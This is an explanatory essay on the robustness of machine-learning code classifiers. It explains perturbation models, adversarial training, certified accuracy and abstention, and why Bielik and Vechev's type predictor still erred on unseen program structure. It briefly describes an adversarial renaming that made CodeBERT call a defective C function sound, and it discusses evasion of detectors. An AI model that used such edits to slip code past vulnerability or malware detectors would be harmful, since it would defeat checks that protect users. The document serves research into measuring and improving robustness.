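# Why robust code classifiers fail on program structures they were never trained on

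## Code classifiers, perturbation models and measures of robustness

A code classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a computer program, or one position in a program, and assigns it a label from a fixed set. The label may be the type of a variable, or a verdict such as "vulnerable" or "malicious". A classifier can be accurate on ordinary code and still change its prediction when someone renames a variable, even though the program behaves exactly as before. Researchers have responded by training classifiers against stated lists of such edits, and for some classifiers they can prove that no edit on the list will change the prediction. This property is called robustness. It concerns edited versions of programs, so a robust classifier can still do badly on an unedited program that contains a piece of syntax missing from its training data.

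JavaScript programmers need not declare whether a variable holds a number or text. In type prediction, a classifier fills in these missing types from context. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) describes each input as a program paired with a position in it, so one file yields many examples. Its 1,000 training programs provided about 140,000 positions to label.

A vulnerability detector usually gives one label to a whole function. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a short C function that they say may return a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid). CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code and English text, correctly labelled the function as defective. When they renamed its two parameters to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`, the model labelled it as sound, although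 the defect was still there.

Malware detectors classify files as malicious or benign, often without access to source code. The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) works on a set of discrete features of the file.

### How a program becomes input

A neural network computes on numbers, so a program must first pass through some intermediate form. For example, a classifier might have to name the return type of this JavaScript function, where the correct label is `string`.

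```javascript
function makeId(user) {
  const prefix = "id-";
  return prefix + user.name;
}
```

The simplest form is a sequence of tokens, which are the words and symbols of the code in order, such as `return`, `prefix`, `+` and `user`. A syntax tree makes the nesting explicit. In the tree for `makeId`, the return statement has one child, a binary expression with the operator `+`. That expression has two children, the identifier `prefix` and a member access that joins `user` to `name`. The inner nodes of a syntax tree typically stand for constructs like loops and conditionals, and the leaves stand for names and constants (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*). A construct is any element of structure, whether a kind of statement, an operator, or a particular combination of nodes.

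A graph keeps the tree and adds edges to it. Bielik and Vechev link the uses of each variable to one another, and each return statement to its function, so that information can pass between distant parts of a program in a few steps.

The form in which a classifier receives a program affects its robustness. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested code2seq, a network that takes as input a sample of paths between leaves of the program's syntax tree. A single edit can disturb several paths at once, and the researchers conjecture that this is why training against edits helped code2seq less than it helped a network that takes plain tokens.

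### The perturbation model

To say that a classifier is robust, one has to say to what. The perturbation model, written Δ(x), is the set of changes to a program x under which the classifier is meant to keep its correct prediction. A particular choice of changes from that set is δ, and x + δ is the program that results. Here are three changes to `makeId`, each applied to the original:

```javascript
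// renaming: user becomes account
function makeId(account) {
  const prefix = "id-";
  return prefix + account.name;
}

// constant substitution: "id-" becomes "ref-"
function makeId(user) {
  const prefix = "ref-";
  return prefix + user.name;
}

// dead code: a block that never runs
function makeId(user) {
  if (false) { let unused = 0; }
  const prefix = "id-";
  return prefix + user.name;
}
```

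The renaming and the dead code don't change the function's behaviour, so they are semantics-preserving transformations. The substitution changes what the function returns, so a user called Ana now gets `ref-Ana` instead of `id-Ana`. But the returned value is still a string, so the correct label is the same and the change is label-preserving. Bielik and Vechev work with this wider class because, for many properties, requiring identical behaviour is stricter than necessary.

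Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Changing a number in a program rarely affects the type of an expression. But changing the number that sets a buffer's size may create or remove a vulnerability, and if it does, a vulnerability detector that gives the same answer for both versions is wrong about one of them. One could allow such edits and recompute the correct label each time, but that requires static analysis or running the program, which Bielik and Vechev note takes a lot of computation.

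Transformations published as semantics-preserving need checking. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 of them, with code that applies to C and C++, from earlier work on models of code. A manual check found that 23 changed what a function did. If an edit alters the correct label and nobody notices, the test scores the correct prediction as an error and the outdated one as correct. Some published robustness figures may therefore be too high or too low.

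Perturbation models also differ between studies. Han and colleagues allow only changes to identifiers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight transformations, including inserting print statements and wrapping the whole method body in a try/catch block. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, a 2025 study of Python programs, mirrors comparisons, turns `for` loops into `while` loops and partly unrolls loops. Bielik and Vechev use renamings, constant substitutions and structural changes. Their structural changes add parameters and arguments, wrap an expression in a conditional (`c ? e : e`), place an expression in an array and read it straight out again, and add unused expressions or object literals as dead code.

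*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) reviewed 45 studies and counted 121 distinct program transformations. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow in 58%. Only 6% replaced a library call with an equivalent one, though programmers often do this. The most popular transformations are those that are easy to automate without breaking the program, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match the ways real programs differ.

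Tests that use the same named transformation can also measure different things. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) examined models that decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and found a substantial gap between their performance on original code and their robustness to rewriting. It also compared different ways of carrying out the same family of rewrites, and found that they could expose different errors even when the locations and number of edits were the same.

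### Ordinary and adversarial training

Training adjusts a classifier f so as to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss over programs and labels drawn from a distribution D:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the expectation:

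$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)} \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

For each program, the inner maximum finds the permitted change that gives the classifier the highest loss, and training then reduces that loss. In practice D is unknown, so the average is over the programs in the training set.

Suppose the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to `string`. In an invented example, p is 0.90 on the original `makeId`, 0.80 after the renaming, 0.85 after the substitution and 0.30 after the dead code is added. The losses are then 0.11, 0.22, 0.16 and 1.20. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original, which is only 0.11, so it has almost nothing left to correct. If these are the only changes available, adversarial training minimizes the largest loss, 1.20.

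Adding transformed programs to the training set, or data augmentation, is a weaker procedure than adversarial training. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) write that data augmentation uses a fixed set of extra examples, which need not be the most damaging ones, while adversarial training generates new examples as the model changes. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) blurs this distinction by describing the main defence for code language models as "adversarial training through data augmentation", and warns that this defence may not carry over to new kinds of attack.

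The mathematical case for adversarial training rests on finding the strongest change in Δ(x). For code, nobody can do that in general.

In practice, the most damaging sequence of transformations is hard to find because there are so many candidates. A function with three arguments and a vocabulary of 5,000 possible names has about 125 billion renamings of its arguments alone. Transformations also combine, so applying eight of them in sequences of five gives 32,768 sequences, even before choosing the names and constants to insert. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Their proof uses an artificial worst case, a program whose variables hold the states of several simple automata and a transformation that moves all the automata forward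 by one letter. Finding the most damaging sequence then amounts to finding a string that every automaton accepts, a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete.

For images, an attacker can use the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Code can't be changed in such small steps, since a program either contains a `while` loop or does not. Gradients help to choose a single name or constant but are of little use for structural rewrites, so Bielik and Vechev sample those at random. They tried 20 modifications per example in each pass of training and 1,300 in testing. Structural edits were about 70 times slower to apply than renamings, because each one required converting the network's input back into a program and then into network input again.

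A test that searches only weakly for damaging perturbations overstates robustness, sometimes greatly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked a network that predicts the names of Java methods by wrapping the method body in a try/catch block. The network's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell by 2.5 points when they chose the name of the exception variable at random, and by 9.4 points when they used gradients to choose it.

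### Accuracy, robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Accuracy is the share of unmodified test programs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change tried from Δ(x), with "no change" as one of the things tried. For n test programs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ tried}\,\}$$

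A search for changes that alter a prediction may miss some. A certificate is a proof that the prediction cannot change within a defined set of changes. In some systems, this proof holds only with a stated high probability. One common method derives the certificate from a vote over many randomly altered copies of the program. Certified accuracy is the share of test programs for which the prediction is both correct and covered by a certificate. Correctness is a separate condition because a prediction can be provably stable and still wrong. Han and colleagues include it in their definition by requiring the certified label to be the true one. Their certificates cover changes to at most a certain number of identifiers, a much narrower set than the edits in most robustness tests.

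Some classifiers can also abstain, or decline to answer, when their confidence falls below a threshold. To measure the robustness of such models, Bielik and Vechev count a program as a success if none of the changes they try leads to a wrong label. An abstention does not count as a wrong label.

Here is a made-up test set of ten programs. To keep things simple, the certificates cover the same Δ(x) that the test searches.

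| Programs | Result on the unmodified program | Results under the changes tried | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | correct | always correct | yes |
| 4–5 | correct | always correct | no |
| 6 | correct | sometimes abstains, never wrong | no |
| 7 | correct | sometimes wrong | no |
| 8–9 | abstains | always abstains | no |
| 10 | wrong | always the same wrong label | yes |

The classifier labels programs 1 to 7 correctly when they are unmodified, so its accuracy is 70%. Excluding the two abstentions, it is right on seven of eight programs, or 87.5%. Only programs 1 to 5 stay correct under every change, so robust accuracy is 50%. Certified accuracy is 30% because one of the four certificates, the one for program 10, guarantees a wrong label. If abstention counts as success, programs 6, 8 and 9 also count as robust, which raises robustness to 80%.

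The same classifier is therefore 30%, 50% or 80% robust, depending on the definition. No search can break programs 1 to 3, but a better search might break 4 or 5, so the true share of programs that stay correct under all of Δ(x) is between 30% and 50%. A classifier that abstained on every program would score 100% under the third definition, so the 80% figure means little unless we also know how often the classifier answers.

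Another common practice is to check only whether the prediction stays the same, regardless of whether it was correct to begin with. This is attractive because it needs no correct labels, and it is the usual approach in the studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed. On the ten programs it also gives 80%, but a different eight pass. Program 10 now passes because its wrong label never changes, and program 6 fails. Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 names for metrics in the 45 studies. Published percentages for "robustness" are often not comparable, even when the task and data are the same.

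All of these measures take a test program and the changes in Δ(x) as their starting point. Now suppose that a programmer writes `makeId` in another way:

```javascript
function makeId(user) {
  const prefix = "id-";
  return `${prefix}${user.name}`;
}
```

The text between the backquotes is a template literal, a construct added to JavaScript in 2015. For any user whose name is a string, the function returns the same value as before, and the correct label is still `string`. But the syntax tree now has a template node in place of the `+` node.

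None of the changes listed by Bielik and Vechev can turn the first version into this one, and neither can the three shown earlier. Renamings and substitutions don't change the shape of the tree. The structural changes add expressions, but only ones built from expressions already in the program and random arithmetic on constants, and the original `makeId` has no template literal. Suppose also that no program in the training data contained one. The template literal is then an unseen construct, meaning that it is absent from the training data and no change in the perturbation model can produce it.

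The `makeId` example involves no attacker. Suppose the classifier labels the first version correctly, and a certificate proves that it keeps that label under every change in Δ(x). The first version then counts as a success for accuracy, robust accuracy and certified accuracy. These results guarantee which label the classifier will give the second version only if that version is also in Δ(x).

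## A type-prediction model that failed on unseen code structure

Bielik and Vechev built a type predictor for JavaScript and TypeScript that could abstain. In its most cautious form, it was correct on 99.93% of the positions it labelled. The few remaining errors were on programs that nobody had edited to fool the model. They reported that these programs "contained code structure not seen during training and not covered by modifications" in Δ(x).

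The predictor combines abstention and adversarial training with two less common techniques. It deletes the connections in each program that seemed irrelevant during training, and it runs several models in sequence, each of which handles the positions the previous one declined to label. The deletions may explain how the errors got past the abstention threshold.

### Data, networks and attacks

Bielik and Vechev took the programs from popular GitHub projects. They kept each project's files together in the training, validation or test set and removed near-duplicate files, so a network could not score well just by remembering code it had already seen. The TypeScript compiler supplied the correct types, using programmers' annotations, library specifications and the other files in each project. The nine labels were `string`, `number`, `boolean`, `void`, four types for functions that take no arguments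 and return one of those four, and a catch-all for everything else.

They compared five neural networks. Two, an LSTM (a network that processes its input in order and keeps a memory of earlier parts) and DeepTyper (an earlier type predictor), take the program as a sequence. The other three, GCN, GGNN and GNT, take it as a graph. Each node in the graph starts with a list of numbers that describes it and repeatedly updates that list using its neighbours' lists, so information travels along the edges.

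To measure robustness, they attacked each position with 1,000 rounds of renaming and 300 rounds of structural edits. In each round, the search picked a random probability and changed each editable place in the program with that probability, so some rounds changed very little and others changed much of the file.

The table gives the results without abstention or deletions, as medians of three runs from the code repository that Bielik and Vechev published.

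| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robustness, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 45.0% | 87.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 52.4% | 87.1% | 55.1% |
| GCN | 82.6% | 49.1% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| GGNN | 86.6% | 52.1% | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| GNT | 89.3% | 47.4% | 88.3% | 50.0% |

Adversarial training helped every network, but by only 0.2 to 7 points, and it lowered each one's accuracy by about a point. Bielik and Vechev blame the size of the input. Networks for code typically take in the whole program, often hundreds of lines, so an edit anywhere can affect every prediction.

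### Learning when to abstain

To let a network abstain, Bielik and Vechev add "abstain" as a tenth label and change the loss. If the network gives probability $p_y$ to the correct type and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ to abstaining, the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln\big(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

The weight $o$ sets how much a correct label is worth compared with an abstention. Suppose a network gives an expression a probability of one half of being a string and one half of being a number. With $o = 9$, guessing gives a loss of −ln 4.5, or about −1.5, while abstaining gives −ln 1, which is 0. Guessing has the lower loss, so the network learns to guess. With $o = 1$, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and abstaining still gives 0, so the network learns to abstain. With these probabilities, the two losses are equal at $o = 2$.

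Training starts with $o$ equal to the number of labels and gradually lowers it to 1. If $o$ started at 1, the network could reach a perfect loss by abstaining on everything. The general technique is called Deep Gamblers, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) lists it among the methods that learn to predict and to abstain together.

After training, the confidence score of an input x is $g(x) = 1 - p_{\text{abstain}}$, and the model answers only if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. Bielik and Vechev choose $h$ so that the answers reach a target accuracy on the data supplied to the training procedure. They were mainly interested in a target of 100%.

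Abstention makes robustness much easier to achieve, because a position counts as robust if no edit leads to a wrong label. An earlier version of the paper, also from 2020, shows how few positions a model can label correctly and still score well on this measure. (That version used a different test set and a shorter attack, and an LSTM scored only 4.2% for robustness there, so its percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.) An LSTM trained to abstain, without adversarial training, correctly labelled 8.5% of the positions in unmodified programs. Under attack, it gave a wrong label at fewer than 0.1% of all positions, but it kept the right label under every edit at only 0.13% of the positions it had labelled correctly. At nearly all the others, some edit made it abstain. A programmer using such a tool would see a type suggestion disappear after renaming a variable.

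### Deleting edges from the program graph

The deletions are meant to stop predictions from depending on irrelevant code. Bielik (2020) illustrates this with the call `parseInt(hex.substr(1), radix)` in the talk slides *Robust Models for Source Code*. The call returns a number whatever its arguments are, so renaming `hex` to `color`, replacing `1` with `42` or writing `radix + 0` doesn't change the type. If the model only receives `parseInt(_, _)`, these edits can't affect its prediction either.

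The procedure learns which parts of the graph to keep. First, a trained network scores each node by how much the loss changes when that node's numbers change slightly. Nodes that score above a cut-off count as relevant. An optimiser then looks for the smallest set of edges that still connects every relevant node to the node that needs a label. Adversarial training continues on the reduced graphs, and the cycle repeats until the set of edges stops shrinking.

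The optimiser selects kinds of edges, and all edges of the same kind stay or go together. The kind of an edge $e$ consists of three things:

$$\phi(e) = (\text{edge type},\ \text{type of start node},\ \text{type of end node})$$

One kind is a syntax-tree edge from a binary expression to a return statement. Let Φ be the set of kinds in the training data. The optimiser picks a subset α ⊆ Φ, and the model keeps an edge e only if $\phi(e) \in \alpha$.

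In a small example from Bielik and Vechev, the model must label node 1, and node 6 is relevant to that label. The path from 6 to 1 runs through node 3, so the optimiser keeps the two kinds of edge on that path. One of those kinds also occurs between nodes 5 and 2, which are irrelevant to the prediction, and the optimiser keeps that edge too. This is slightly wasteful but deliberate, because if the decision about an edge depended on the whole program, a distant edit could change what the model keeps, and the old problem would return.

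The deletions made a large difference. In the earlier version of the paper, a graph transformer with abstention and adversarial training correctly labelled only 2% of positions, and 29% of those labels stayed correct under every edit. With the deletions and the sequence of models added, it correctly labelled 24% of positions, and 96% of those labels stayed correct under every edit.

### A sequence of models

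A model with a target accuracy of 100% leaves most positions unlabelled, so Bielik and Vechev add the labels it did give to the programs and train a new model, with its own selection of edges, on the remaining positions. Once one model has labelled the call to `parseInt` as a number, the next can learn that the variable `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` has the same type. They stop when a new model labels no more positions.

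In the earlier version of the paper, this took five models for a target of 100% and twelve for a target of 99%. With the 99% target, a single model would have made predictions for 18% of positions, and the twelve together made predictions for 39%.

This arrangement also carries a risk that they do not report measuring. If one model mislabels an expression, the next models receive the wrong label as if it were correct.

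### What the percentages count

With all four techniques, and with the last model in the sequence obliged to answer wherever the others had abstained, the GGNN reached 87.7% accuracy and 67.0% robustness. Both figures are shares of the same test set. The log in the repository of Bielik and Vechev covers 25,120 positions:

| Result for the GGNN | Positions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and stayed correct under every edit tried | 16,819 | 67.0% |
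| Correct, but some edit led to a wrong label | 5,214 | 20.8% |
| Wrong on the unmodified program | 3,087 | 12.3% |

In his talk, Bielik presented robustness as rising from 45% to 57% and then 67%. The GGNN itself started higher, at 52.1%, so the full method gained about 15 points.

The other main result is for a GNT that could abstain and did so on about 70% of positions. Its accuracy was 99.93% and its robustness 99.98%. It seems impossible for robustness to exceed accuracy. The robustness test includes the unmodified program, so a model can't be wrong at fewer positions under attack than without one.

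The two percentages must have different denominators. Accuracy is measured only on the positions that the model labelled, while robustness is measured on all positions, with abstentions counted as successes. If the GNT was tested on the same 25,120 positions as the GGNN, it labelled roughly 7,500. An error rate of 0.07% on those is about five positions, and 0.02% of 25,120 is also about five. These estimates use rounded percentages, but they suggest that the same five or so mistakes account for both figures and that the attack added few or none.

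The earlier version of the paper supports this reading. With the target at 100%, no edit led to a wrong label at any position where the model had been right or had abstained. At the looser target of 99%, Bielik and Vechev note that most of the robustness errors were already errors on the original programs. Testing hundreds of edits per position revealed almost no new errors, but the model still got a few ordinary programs from GitHub wrong.

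### The errors that remained

The published paper attributes these last errors to "several samples" with unseen structure, while the earlier version counted two. Each sample is a position in a program, not a whole program, so several errors could come from one file with one unusual construct.

The paper, its appendices and the repository's README don't show the code that the model got wrong. But the repository includes trained models and a link to the data, so someone could try to recover the positions where the model failed.

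The changes permitted by Δ(x) only rename variables and object fields, substitute constants, add parameters or arguments, wrap expressions in conditionals or arrays, and add dead code. None of them can add a loop, a `switch` statement, a class or a template literal to a program that has none. If such a construct was also missing from the training programs, adversarial training could not produce it.

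The diagnosis is plausible, but Bielik and Vechev do not report a test of it. One could add programs with the missing construct to the training set, retrain, and see whether the errors disappear. One could also rewrite each failing program without the construct and check whether the model then gets it right. Without such a comparison, we can't rule out that something else about those programs caused the errors.

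There is also no failure rate for unseen constructs. Calculating one would require knowing how many test programs contained an unseen construct, and at how many of those positions the model was right or abstained. The threshold may have made the model abstain in most of these cases, with the handful of errors being exceptions. Or unseen structure may account for a good share of the GGNN's 3,087 errors on unmodified programs, which have no breakdown by cause.

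### How an unseen construct could get through

Bielik and Vechev don't explain how the unfamiliar structure led to a wrong label. Their definitions suggest one possible explanation, described next, but it is an inference and not something they observed.

Suppose the model is given the version of `makeId` that returns a template literal, but no training program contained one. In the function's syntax tree, an edge joins the template node to the return statement. Φ holds only the kinds of edge that occur in the training data, so this edge's kind is not in Φ or its subset α. The model therefore deletes the edge and, for the same reason, the edges between the template node and its contents. The return statement stays in the graph but loses its direct connection to the value it returns.

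The model might now correctly abstain. But the same network computes the confidence score from the same reduced graph, so the score can't reflect what was deleted. If the remaining graph looks like that of a function with a bare `return;`, the network could predict a `void` return type with high confidence.

This can happen even when the construct is not new to the language. The training programs might often assign template literals to variables but never have one directly after `return`. The model would then have seen the node type but not the kind of edge that connects it to `return`.

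Graph networks can fail on unfamiliar structure even without deletion, so deletion is not the only possible cause. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) studies local patterns, each consisting of a node and its neighbours up to a fixed number of steps away. The paper proves that if the test graphs contain patterns missing from the training graphs, then for any task a graph network can solve, some setting of its weights succeeds on the training graphs and fails on the test graphs. This doesn't prove that training will produce those weights, but in experiments on synthetic graphs, training tended to do so when the large test graphs contained patterns missing from the small training graphs.

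In either case, the threshold should have made the model abstain. Bielik and Vechev trained a separate abstention score because a neural network's ordinary probabilities can be unjustifiably high on inputs far from its training data. But they trained that score, too, on familiar programs and their permitted edits.

This was normal practice. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, write that most earlier abstention methods assume that deployment data follow the same distribution as the training data. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), the few studies that drop this assumption have mostly neglected cases where the inputs change but the set of labels does not. The template literal is such a case, because the function still returns a string.

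Moving the threshold may not help much, because the model still answers for the inputs with the highest scores and abstains on the rest. If a misread template literal scores higher than most familiar programs, the model can avoid that error only by abstaining on those programs too. Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling scores, the usual correction for overconfidence, rarely changes their ranking and so does little to improve abstention. They treat distribution shift as a separate source of error that needs its own remedy.

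Research on images offers a partial parallel to the deleted edges. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to miss small changes that altered the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that the problem grew with the size of the perturbations the models could withstand. In one of its tests, a pre-trained model still gave the original label for 96% of 100 images altered with the aim of changing the correct label. Those images lay within the perturbations the defences covered, so they are not unseen constructs. But a type predictor that discards part of a program to gain stability similarly risks discarding something it needs.

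### More diverse data or a larger Δ(x)

Bielik and Vechev conclude from the errors that the training programs should be diverse enough to contain all the features of the language and the unusual ways people use them. Failing that, they say, Δ(x) should be expressive enough for adversarial training to discover such cases by itself.

In the earlier version of the paper, they trained on about ten times as many programs. Under ordinary training, the graph transformer's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.4%, but its robustness stayed at about 54%. Adversarial training on the larger set brought robustness to only 56.9%. They do not say whether the errors on unfamiliar structure went away. More data should leave fewer constructs unseen, which could account for part of the gain in accuracy, but it did not make the predictions stable under edits.

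Large language models have since been trained on much more code, but edits still cause errors in the models that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025. For *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, a 2024 study of type prediction, researchers applied behaviour-preserving edits to Python and TypeScript files step by step until a StarCoderBase model got a type wrong. They collected enough such cases to build data sets. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) covers a harder task, in which models write formal specifications for a program and a verifier checks them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worst of the three models tested for robustness, failed on 39.2% of the rewritten programs whose originals it had handled. Both studies edited programs that the models could already handle, so they don't measure how often those models fail on constructs missing from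 their training data.

A more expressive Δ(x) has a precedent in the same group's earlier paper, *Learning a Static Analyzer from Data* (Bielik, Raychev and Vechev, 2016), which learns rules for working out which objects a JavaScript variable can refer to. In the paper's example, the only training program creates an object, stores it in `b` and then runs `a = b`. A learner could pick up the correct rule, "look at the right-hand side of the assignment", or the rule "look at the statement before the assignment", which gives the correct answer for this program by accident. The system searches for modified programs that expose such accidents, adds them to the training data and learns again. Here, inserting `var c = 1` just before `a = b` is enough, because the bad rule then concludes that `a` refers to the value of `c`.

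The modifications in that system can change what a program does, so it can reach cases that label-preserving edits cannot. However, every modified program then needs a new correct label. Bielik and colleagues could get these labels by running the programs. Bielik and Vechev avoided the need for new labels by using only label-preserving edits. Even with a source of correct labels, the search starts from existing programs and applies predefined modifications, so it will reach a template literal only if one of those modifications can create it.

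## What a robustness guarantee says and what it leaves open

Written as a formula, a robustness guarantee for a program x is the condition

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \subseteq \Delta(x)$$

This condition does not include the correct label y, so a guarantee can hold even when the prediction is wrong. It also doesn't cover programs outside Δ(x), which the classifier may label in any way. An unseen construct can therefore cause an error on x itself or on a program outside Δ(x).

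### A stable prediction can be wrong

Published definitions of robustness differ on whether the stable label must also be correct. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, requires every allowed version of an input to receive its true label. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) defines the certified region as the set of changes that do not alter the model's prediction. One can check the stricter condition on a test set with known labels. When the classifier is used on a new program, the true label is unknown, so a certificate can show only that the prediction is stable.

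*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how researchers present certificates. It states as a theorem that a certificate's existence doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input, because incorrect predictions can have certificates too. The paper also points out that the size of a certificate is a distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the input is already adversarial, the model may classify that nearest input correctly.

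Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class, with an expectation of 0.75. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by a vote over noisy copies of the input, would certify this prediction at every point. If the predicted class is `string` and 40% of the test positions have that type, the classifier has certificates for 100% of the positions but an accuracy of 40%.

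The same thing can happen with an unseen construct. If a type predictor labels the template-literal version of `makeId` as `void`, a certificate computed for that version may prove that the label stays `void` under every renaming. Wrong predictions don't necessarily get smaller certificates than correct ones. Cullen and colleagues say that adversarial examples may get smaller ones, since they tend to lie close to a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. There is even less reason to expect a smaller certificate for the template literal, because nobody chose it for being close to a boundary.

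Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions.

### Programs outside every guaranteed neighbourhood

Ideally, a proof would cover every reasonable input. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that proofs usually cover less because the set of reasonable inputs is hard to define, even for handwritten digits. Its proofs cover only small neighbourhoods around test examples, on the assumption that inputs close to valid ones are also reasonable.

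These neighbourhoods can leave out nearly all the inputs of interest. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) reports that verified neighbourhoods of the training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered 0% of the test images. A test image can be much further from its closest training image than that training image is from an adversarial example. A valid neighbourhood must exclude the adversarial example, so it is too small to include such a test image, however good the verification software is.

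*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a later example, using a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the advice is "weak left". More reference points would cover more of it.

Both papers propose larger regions, each made up of all inputs that switch the same selected neurons on and off. In the 2022 paper, these regions covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images, but one image with the true label 7 fell in the region verified for the digit 1. A larger region guarantees the same prediction for more inputs, but that prediction can still be wrong for some of them.

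The percentages don't apply to code, where Δ(x) is a list of allowed edits rather than a distance. A new program is inside a guaranteed neighbourhood only if those edits can turn some certified program into it. That will be true of a copied function with renamed variables, but rarely of a function someone wrote independently.

So even for ordinary new programs, the reason to trust the classifier is mostly statistical: it did well on a sample of test programs from the same distribution. An unseen construct undermines this argument too, because the test sample may contain no program that uses it.

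### Adversarial perturbations and unseen constructs compared

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* uses a standard definition of an adversarial perturbation as a small change to a correctly classified input that changes the model's prediction, assuming the correct label stays the same. An error on a construct absent from the training data need not meet any of these conditions.

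| Question | Adversarial perturbation | Unseen construct |
|---|---|---|
| Does the error need an adversary? | Usually someone searches for the edit, though an innocent renaming can have the same effect | No, although an attacker could use an unfamiliar construct on purpose |
| Is there a correctly classified reference program? | Yes, the original x | Not necessarily |
| Do we know that the correct label is unchanged? | Yes, if every edit in Δ(x) really preserves it | No, because there may be no earlier version to take the label from |
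| Could a search over Δ(x) find the error? | Yes, if the search is good enough | No |
| What would repair it? | Adversarial training on the edit, or a model that cannot react to it | Labelled programs with the construct, an edit that produces it, or abstention |

A search that finds no error is evidence of robustness only for the kinds of edits it can sample. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) shows that a random search can miss a real violation with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If each sampled edit has probability s of changing the prediction, N independent samples all miss the error with probability $(1-s)^N$. For s = 0.001 and N = 1,300, that is about 27%, so a longer search would probably find the error. If the error occurs only on an unseen construct, which the search never samples, s is zero and the probability of missing it is 1 for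 any N.

The line between the two columns depends on the training data and on Δ(x). If someone adds to Δ(x) an edit that rewrites string concatenation as a template literal, the second version of `makeId` becomes a perturbation of the first. It then has a reference program and a known label, so adversarial training can use it. This works because the two versions are equivalent and the rewrite is simple. Such an edit is much harder to write for a construct like `yield`, which lets a JavaScript function pause and hand back values one at a time, because most existing functions have no natural counterpart that uses it.

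### A bound for mixed data

Robust accuracy on a test set still limits how badly the classifier can do overall, provided that unseen constructs are rare. Let P be the distribution of the test programs, and let R be the classifier's robust accuracy on it. Suppose that a share p of the programs in use contain unseen constructs and come from some other distribution U, while the rest follow P. The programs in use then have the distribution

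$$Q = (1-p)\,P + p\,U$$

Let u be the robust accuracy on U. Averaging over the two groups gives

$$R_Q = (1-p)\,R + p\,u$$

Nothing in the test constrains u, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$(1-p)\,R \;\le\; R_Q \;\le\; (1-p)\,R + p$$

The table applies this to two classifiers, with an assumed p of 3%.

| Robust accuracy on the test set | Lowest in use | Highest in use | Error on the test set | Largest error in use |
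|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 33% | 35.0% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The range is three points wide in both rows, but it matters far more for the better classifier. Its error can grow about 31-fold, and in that worst case 97% of its errors are on unseen constructs. For the weaker classifier, that share is under 9%, so its developers would gain more by improving it on familiar programs. Unseen constructs become the main concern only once a classifier is very reliable on everything else. This fits Bielik and Vechev's type predictor, whose few remaining errors included some on programs with unfamiliar structure.

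The bound assumes that R is exact and that the test set contains no unseen constructs. If a weak search overstated R, the true range is lower.

Of the two unknowns, p is easier to estimate because it requires no labels. For a simple construct, such as a kind of syntax-tree node, one can parse the programs in use and count those that contain a kind missing from the training data. Estimating u requires a small number of labels. If someone labels 100 randomly chosen programs with unseen constructs, and the 99.9% classifier gets all of them right under every change, then u is at least 97% with 95% confidence, and the largest overall error falls from 3.1% to about 0.19%.

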